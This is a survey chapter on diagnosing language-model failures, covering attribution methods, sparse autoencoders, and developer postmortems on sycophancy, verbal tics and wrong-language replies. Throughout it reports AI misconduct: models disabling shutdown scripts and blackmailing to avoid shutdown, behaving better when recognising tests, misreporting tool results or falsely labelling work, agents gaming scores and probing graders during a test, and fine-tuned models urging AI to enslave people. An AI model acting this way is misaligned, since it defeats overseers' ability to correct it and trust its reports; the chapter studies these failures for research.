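Unlike a developer examining a new model, an investigator in these games also knows that there is a fault, and that it is probably a single habit that can be described in a sentence. A new model may have many small, overlapping faults, or a bad answer may have several minor causes. Scores on planted faults therefore can't be converted directly into success rates for such cases. They are more useful for ruling methods out, since a method that misses a simple planted fault needs other evidence before anyone relies on it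 to find a subtle one.

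## Studies of failures nobody planted

When a model fails on its own, it may be unclear where the failure starts. A wrong total at the end of a calculation may come from one wrong digit twenty lines earlier, with every later step following correctly from it. To apply the methods described so far, an investigator has to find that digit and decide what to compare it with.

### The first wrong token and its alternative

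Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on errors that small language models made on ordinary benchmarks. They asked why the model gave the first wrong token a higher logit than another token that would have led to a correct answer. The quantity to explain is the gap between the two logits:

Δ = z(wrong) − z(right)

The two tokens' probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels in their ratio:

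p(wrong) / p(right) = exp(z(wrong)) / exp(z(right)) = exp(Δ)

A gap of 1 therefore means the wrong token is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as the right one, whether the probabilities are 54% and 20% or 5.4% and 2%. Tan and colleagues kept only failures with a gap above 1, partly because rounding the model's numbers more coarsely can shift the gap by about 0.5. Using the gap also removes anything that raises both logits equally, such as both tokens being grammatical.

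They divided the gap among the words of the prompt with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and splits each number among the numbers that produced it. For example, if the gap is 2a − 3b, with a = 4 and b = 1, then the gap is 5, of which a receives +8 and b receives −3. Most steps in a language model are not simple sums, so they chose a version called AttnLRP, which replaces those steps with linear approximations. In practice, the program multiplies each activation by a modified gradient, which takes only one backward pass. Words with positive scores favour the wrong token over the right one, and words with negative scores do the opposite.

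### Which failures could be analysed

The failures came from openly available Qwen3 models. Those on GAIA2, where the text averages more than 12,000 tokens, came from the 4-billion-parameter version, and the rest came from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions, such as using no commas | 265 | 20.8% |
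| GAIA2 | Completing long tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing short programs | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. Four large language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. To find an alternative token, Tan and colleagues looked through the failing model's ten most likely tokens for one that would put the answer back on course. If none would, they looked at a larger model's suggestions and, as a last resort, tried to think of one themselves.

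On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures dropped out because no alternative token rescued the answer. On EvalPlus, the more common problem was identifying the first wrong token, which ruled out 43% of failures. (These exclusion figures are approximate. For IFEval they add up to 86.5%, which would leave fewer usable cases than the table gives.)

The excluded failures probably differ from the rest. A model that can't solve a problem will soon go wrong again after someone corrects one token, so the method mostly selects cases where the model was one token away from success. Those may be the easiest failures to explain, and someone debugging a deployed system can't work on only those.

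Even in the remaining cases, the location of the error was somewhat uncertain. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. Even a small gap can matter, because an attribution explains only one token and its neighbour may have a different explanation. The choice of alternative seems to matter less. When Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the error stayed the same.

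### What the attributions revealed

In one IFEval failure, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. In its attribution, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so the instruction did not push the model away from the comma. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word had a clear negative score.

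Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common one on all four benchmarks. The opposite pattern, overweighting an irrelevant token, was more frequent in programming and app tasks than in the others. In one example, the model had to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers given in either order. The function should have started counting from the smaller number, but the model made it start from the first, a. The characters "(a" in the function's opening line received a high score, though they were irrelevant to that choice.

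For most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers could see one of these patterns from the scores on the input alone. But identifying the pattern took judgement, and two annotators working independently agreed in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their definitions, agreement rose to 83% on 24 new programming cases.

"Underweighting a relevant token" also comes close to restating the error, because if a model breaks a rule against commas, the rule evidently had too little effect. The attribution is more informative when it rules something out. If the word "commas" had pushed strongly against the error, an engineer would have looked for whatever outweighed it. But neither result would explain why training left the model insensitive to the rule, which a developer would need to know to prevent similar errors.

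The scores may be more directly useful for changing a prompt. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the words AttnLRP scored highest, one by one, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. They had to mask 1.7 words on average, compared with 3.7 when they ranked the words by plain gradients. However, they counted a switch to any other token as a success, even if that token was also wrong, and they don't report results for masking words at random. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using AttnLRP instead of gradients than for using attribution to repair prompts.

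Errors in mathematics were much harder to explain. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415, and wrote "1.4" followed by "0" instead of "1". No word in the prompt caused the error, which arose somewhere in the model's calculation. Tan and colleagues could not locate it with their attribution graphs, because each node combined all the numbers in an activation into a single score. They suggest that explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons.

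The graphs did add detail in some other cases. One prompt was a request for names for a tonic, followed by the instruction "First repeat the request above word for word". The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of the opening bracket that should have started its answer. The gap between the two was 5.25, or odds of about 190 to 1 in favor of "First". According to the graph, support for the bracket overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but "First" regained the lead through large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23.

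This describes how the error developed, but the text supports a simpler diagnosis. "First" came right after the request in the prompt, so the model had probably just continued copying. An engineer could test that without a graph by moving the instruction before the request and rerunning the model.

### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval prompts that the smallest model had failed. The larger models usually preferred the right token. In these corrected cases, the instructions, the task description and the answer so far all had negative scores, which means they favoured the right token. In the uncorrected cases, the scores were nearly the same for every model size. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models genuinely improve rather than exploit accidental cues.

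The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The scores divide up the logit gap, so we would expect them to become more negative if the gap becomes negative. The prompts were also chosen because the smallest model had failed them, and almost any other model would do better on such a list. The instructions themselves changed from not opposing the error to opposing it, which is more informative because a model that avoided commas for some unrelated reason would not necessarily show this change.

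In a similar test, Tan and colleagues took prompts that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and repeated the attribution at later checkpoints. The scores changed mostly during fine-tuning, especially between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000. They changed less during later reinforcement learning. An engineer could use a record like this to narrow down which period of training corrected a fault, and then examine the data from that period.

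Sorting failures into types automatically was less successful. In 23 failures that the input scores had not explained, the researchers found three typical patterns in how support for the wrong token built up through the layers. But these patterns were unrelated to the source of the support, such as earlier words or the token that marks the start of the text. A developer with thousands of failures would still have to read the graphs individually or find another way to group the failures.

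### A circuit behind an invented answer

Some wrong answers occur because the model lacks the information and answers anyway, not because it slips at one token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, determines whether it can answer a question.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said that it had no record of him. The graph contained a group of features for being unable to answer. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group directly, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened its activation. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group,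 and the model answered "Basketball".

If this account is right, activating the "known answer" features for Batkin should make the model invent an answer. When they were activated, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical", as if it were unsure. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they had found only part of the mechanism.

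They then studied a hallucination, an invented statement that a model presents as fact, that had occurred without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, the model declined to answer that question too.

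The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it knew his papers. This is a better diagnosis than a label on an active feature, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in the case that had gone wrong. If this is right, the model should invent details more often about people it recognises but knows little about than about people it doesn't recognise, which anyone can test by asking it questions. A developer could also train the model on examples that admit ignorance about some famous people, then check whether it invents less about others.

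Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, and the interventions take further time. This success rate may be acceptable for investigating a known failure, since the researcher can try another method, but it is a more serious problem for a safety check, because finding nothing would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about using their graphs to show that a model is safe.

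### Broad bad behaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is another fault that researchers did not plant, although they caused it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, producing answers such as recommendations of harmful actions and claims that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

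In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad bad behaviour did not appear, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something from the context about what kind of assistant would supply such code unasked.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the features that had changed most. Several seemed to represent characters or styles of speech. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called a toxic persona, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced bad answers,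 and weakening it in the misaligned model reduced them. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned.

These interventions support a diagnosis of why the damage spread. The fine-tuning could strengthen a pattern the model had already learned in pretraining, for a kind of character that behaves badly in many situations, so it didn't have to teach the model a new rule for every subject.

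The researchers also found that fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. This simple repair is useful, but it is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because an engineer who had never looked inside the model could have tried it. Steering the feature is a more relevant test. The researchers also already knew which training data had caused the problem. If the same feature became active in a commercial model after training on hundreds of datasets, the developer could use it to anticipate the kind of behaviour to expect, but would still have to find the dataset responsible.

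### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The persona study is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, which have done worse than other methods in several direct comparisons. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, with test prompts that differed in kind from the training prompts. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. The team had expected readable features to transfer better to unfamiliar prompts than a direction fitted to the raw activations. Partly because of this result, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

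A plausible reason for the result is that an autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. A classifier trained only on its features can't use the information that the reconstruction leaves out, but a probe on the raw activations can. The classifier might still do better than the probe if labelled examples were scarce, because a few clean features would give it fewer ways to fit accidental patterns.

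*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested classifiers under four conditions where such an advantage might appear: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In every condition, classifiers based on autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression on the activations, averaged over many datasets. The autoencoders initially seemed helpful for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, both common causes of failures, but simpler methods found similar problems.

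*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions earlier successes in which studies used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example, and not all compared the result carefully with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that researchers may have been improving the wrong measure. Newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but that accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful they are.

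AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to controlling models, testing whether methods could detect a given concept in the activations of Gemma 2 models and make those models write about it. Prompting worked best for control, followed by fine-tuning. Simple methods, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept, worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

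These tests all began with a concept that someone had already chosen, but an investigator facing an unexplained failure may not know what to look for. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering unsuspected features, such as the distinction between known and unknown people. In the auditing benchmark with hidden behaviours, however, sparse autoencoders rarely helped an investigator even with discovery. It seems reasonable to use them to generate ideas when simpler methods have produced none, and to switch to a probe once there is a specific property to test.

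### Locating a fact and changing it

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that a fault should be repaired where its source was located. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied facts such as the city where a landmark stands. They located each fact with a form of activation patching, adding noise to the tokens for the landmark, restoring the normal activations at one layer, and measuring how far the right answer recovered. They then edited the model's weights at various layers to replace the fact with a new one.

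The layers where restoring activations (patching) had the largest effect were not reliably the layers where editing worked best. The choice of layer to edit predicted editing success much better than the patching results did, and adding the patching results barely improved the prediction.

Both measurements can be correct. Suppose a model retrieves the city's name at layer 6, and later layers carry it to the output. Restoring the activation at layer 6 brings back the right answer. But changing the weights at layer 10 to add a different city may override it, even though layer 10 played no part in retrieving the original. Patching measures where information passes through the model during a run, while an edit can succeed at any layer from which the new information reaches the output.

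In their analysis of natural failures, Tan and colleagues found that the largest changes in attribution occurred mostly between layers 20 and 26 of a 28-layer model, and they advise engineers to aim corrections at the final six to eight layers. This advice may be good, but the location of the changes is not enough to show that it is. To test it, an engineer would have to make the same correction at several depths and compare how well it works on new prompts and how much it disturbs other behaviour.

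### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with progress, its own and others'. It still found partial explanations useful. But sparse autoencoders still left significant reconstruction errors, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a component, which made the effects of interventions hard to interpret. Many methods also struggled with long chains of thought and with agents that use tools, where much of current models' important behaviour occurs. Nanda, who leads the team, went further in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, calling the most ambitious version of the project probably dead.

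Under the new approach, researchers choose an important problem and a measurable task that stands in for it, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. For open-ended exploration, the team recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then checking whether the findings help with a real task.

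*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

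This is a natural failure with a diagnosis, a prediction and a successful repair, all without examining any activations. But the repair doesn't fully rule out the more worrying explanation, because a model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might also comply with a sufficiently forceful instruction. One could test between the two explanations by putting an equally unimportant obstacle, unrelated to shutdown, in the way of the mathematics and seeing whether the model removes it just as often.

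Simple methods can also use a model's internals. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one direction.

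DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell whether the model's awareness of the test had been hiding such behaviour or the intervention caused it as a side effect. This concern is worth taking seriously because, in the auditing benchmark, steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have. A comparison with random directions would help here too.

### The case for deeper understanding

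Leo Gao, who led the work on language models with very few connections, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. His group's bracket-counting circuit, for example, correctly predicted errors on new inputs. A probe for bracket depth would not have led to those predictions so directly. But the circuit came from a small model trained to be readable, and DeepMind sees no sign that this kind of training will become cheap enough for frontier models.

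Other critics object to the way DeepMind judges progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that research on a model's internals takes more resources than research on its outputs. If both must compete on the same practical task, it argues, the internal methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubts that anyone can plan a major discovery by starting from its uses, citing Newton and Darwin. DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity and that the most important insights may come from such work. But it thinks too many already work this way because they find it more appealing.

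*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives two examples in reply to the complaint that the field has produced little of practical value. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to develop a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. These are real benefits, but they are improvements in design and don't show that deep explanations help engineers with particular failures. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, but agrees with the pragmatists at least that research must be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

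For an engineer with a failure to fix, the evidence favours DeepMind's order of work. Reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt fixed the Gemini case, and would probably have been enough for the copied word "First". The argument for deeper methods is stronger when the model's own text is uninformative or misleading. Claude's answer about Karpathy contained no sign that the model had mistaken a familiar name for knowledge of his papers, which the researchers discovered by examining its features. Such cases may become more common if newer models' reasoning text keeps getting less useful for monitoring, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

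## Developers' reports of failures traced to a cause

Changing a prompt can stop a failure without removing its cause, and the developer's next model may fail the same way. Tracing a failure to its cause in training usually requires access that only the developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such investigations since 2025. Their methods ranged from counting words to reading activations, and some of their diagnoses are much better supported than others.

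### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The blogger Willison (2025) had criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", but compared this longer one to a good postmortem after a service outage.

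The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that these clicks sometimes favoured agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment.

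The rollback supports only part of that diagnosis. It removed every change at once, so the return of more balanced answers suggests that something in the update was responsible, but does not show which changes were. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each looked beneficial. The harm may have come from a combination, as with the words "not" and "bad". Testing every combination of even three changes would require eight models, and OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

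OpenAI is more specific about why it missed the problem. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the new version did well on its other tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had probably rewarded flattery in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. The pneumonia test had a similar flaw, because its patients had received the same care as the training patients.

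### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

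OpenAI found the first useful clue by sorting the mentions of goblins by the personality that the user had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. If the model had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the pattern.

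To test this, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring those answers, and a reward with no preference would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time.

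The pattern is probably not an accident, but it doesn't prove that the creatures themselves raised the reward. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring it again. If the reward favored playfulness in general, a fix that removed only the creatures might leave the model to develop some other verbal habit.

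The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to other responses. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. The model writes rewarded answers that mention goblins, the company reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes goblins even more likely. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

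OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the withdrawal, but this is weak evidence about the reward, because the personality accounted for two thirds of the mentions and removing it would be expected to lower the count anyway. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the account of reused answers. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex telling it not to talk about creatures. Training a model without the reward or the affected examples would test the diagnosis better, but the report doesn't include such a model.

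The published account contains no analysis of activations. Counts, score comparisons and a word search were enough to find the cause, partly because "goblin" is easy to search for. Flattery has no comparable search term, so the same approach would have been harder to apply to GPT-4o.

### A misreported tool result

Anthropic relied much more on a model's internals in two cases from early 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

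The researchers looked for an intention to mislead because a sparse autoencoder had found active features related to bugs and deception. They then computed an attribution graph, which suggested a more ordinary explanation. The model had already worked out an answer while reading the problem, before it used the tool. When it wrote its reply, a feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier calculation competed with one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result, and the first feature had more influence.

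Features for deception became active after the model wrote 491. At that point, an activation oracle described the assistant as trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model substituted its own answer without intending to deceive, then registered that its report was misleading.

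Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add that the text descriptions of the activations mentioned deception at the point where the model misreported the tool's result, but not before. This timing supports Anthropic's reading. The later signals are weaker evidence because both numbers were in the text by then. The activations could have represented the conversation as misleading just because the numbers didn't match, which wouldn't explain why the model wrote 491.

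The graph also explains only part of the failure. It shows where the number came from, but not why the model presented its own answer as the tool's when it could have written "the tool returned 492, but I get 491". Explaining that would require looking at the whole reply, and the graph covers only one token. The system prompt may have contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that it described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately.

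Neither account reports suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then write 492. An engineer could also test the diagnosis without access to the activations, by giving the model problems too hard to solve before the tool runs. If the model substitutes answers it has already calculated, it should do so less often on these problems. The system card doesn't identify a cause in training or describe a fix.

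### Replies in the wrong language

In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such message came from a distressed user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered it in Russian.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", the obvious suspect, with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Anthropic's activation oracle mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word. In five conversations, each with a different language, the researchers found that the model represented the language of its eventual reply long before it wrote anything. The oracle rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so these results were not simply due to a tendency to mention foreign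 languages.

The later paper went further than the system card and examined the training data. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language without good evidence, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of translation and reply in the original language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

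This is a good diagnosis because it predicted something specific that the researchers could look up. It still lacks the final step of training the model without the malformed pairs and checking whether it stops switching languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the examples "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic goes further in a summary on its website, saying that the data "caused" the behaviour. The paper does not report how many malformed pairs there were or whether anyone removed them.

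The two publications are not independent evidence about the activations either. The system card's "activation oracle" wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, and it seems to have been the tool that the paper later presented as a natural language autoencoder. Such a tool often invents details. When describing a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more often right. The references to Russian were a broad theme and recurred in this way. They were also unprompted, whereas an oracle asked whether the user was Russian might have guessed yes.

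### Blackmail in a test scenario

In a more serious failure, models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic investigated this mainly by training models in different ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make the model harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI.

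The developers now think a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the character called Claude without fully replacing what the model had learned about AIs in general.

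The researchers then tried to fill the gap. They measured the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | About 3% |
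| A larger set of those answers | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most informative. In its examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so none of them resembled the test. They totaled 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%. The quality of the reasons therefore mattered much more than the refusals themselves.

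In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The third explanation predicts this drop if the model had been falling back on the behaviour of fictional AIs. But good examples might also counteract a harmful reward, so a successful repair doesn't show which of the three explanations was right. The same problem arose with emergent misalignment, where a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour whatever had gone wrong inside the model.

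Kutasov and colleagues try to rule out the other two explanations by pointing out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new data. This is reasonable evidence against a faulty reward for harmlessness, but weaker evidence against side effects from training for other skills, because the experiment used only tasks that target harmlessness. One could test for side effects by running reinforcement learning on programming and similar tasks alone, then measuring blackmail again.

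The report also shows that training a model on scenarios similar to a test can correct the behavior that the test measures while leaving much of the underlying fault in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

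### Repairing ten failures without diagnosing them

Some researchers try to repair failures without diagnosing their causes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, caving in to users' opinions, invented claims and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Five agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

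On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Progress on each benchmark was measured as the fraction of the gap to the maximum score that the model closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% on a test with a maximum of 100% counted as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. For example, closing 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

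For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the faults in almost all automated conversations designed to provoke them. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much like the narrow repair of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

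None of this required anyone to know why a model had the fault. To stop models caving in to users, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach the agents took from earlier research. Such methods may be enough for a known and measurable fault. But an agent can't optimise against a fault that no benchmark measures, and Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a main limitation. They also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the original cause remained in the developer's data or rewards, the next model could acquire the same fault, as GPT-5.5 did with goblins.

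In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. The agent had optimised for this same audit, so the 65% score may overstate the model's improvement outside it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a related danger, that automated research can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to repair.

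### Inferring a motive from written reasoning

When a failure consists of many actions, investigators often ask what the model was trying to achieve. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said they did so to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the research organisation then sent two employees and a contractor to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to a summary on noze's company blog, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR inferred that the agents were instead mainly trying to learn how the program that scored the test worked.

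The two motives could lead to many of the same actions, so telling them apart depends largely on the agents' written reasoning, which can be false or incomplete. According to the noze summary, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to and labelled its work as macro-free. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but its written output did not.

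An experiment that gives agents the scoring program's code could also help identify why they go looking for it. Having the code should make them less likely to look if they want to understand the program, but should make less difference if they want the solutions. Identifying the motive would still not explain how training caused it, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish how such motives arise from training and deployment.

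### Which methods found the causes

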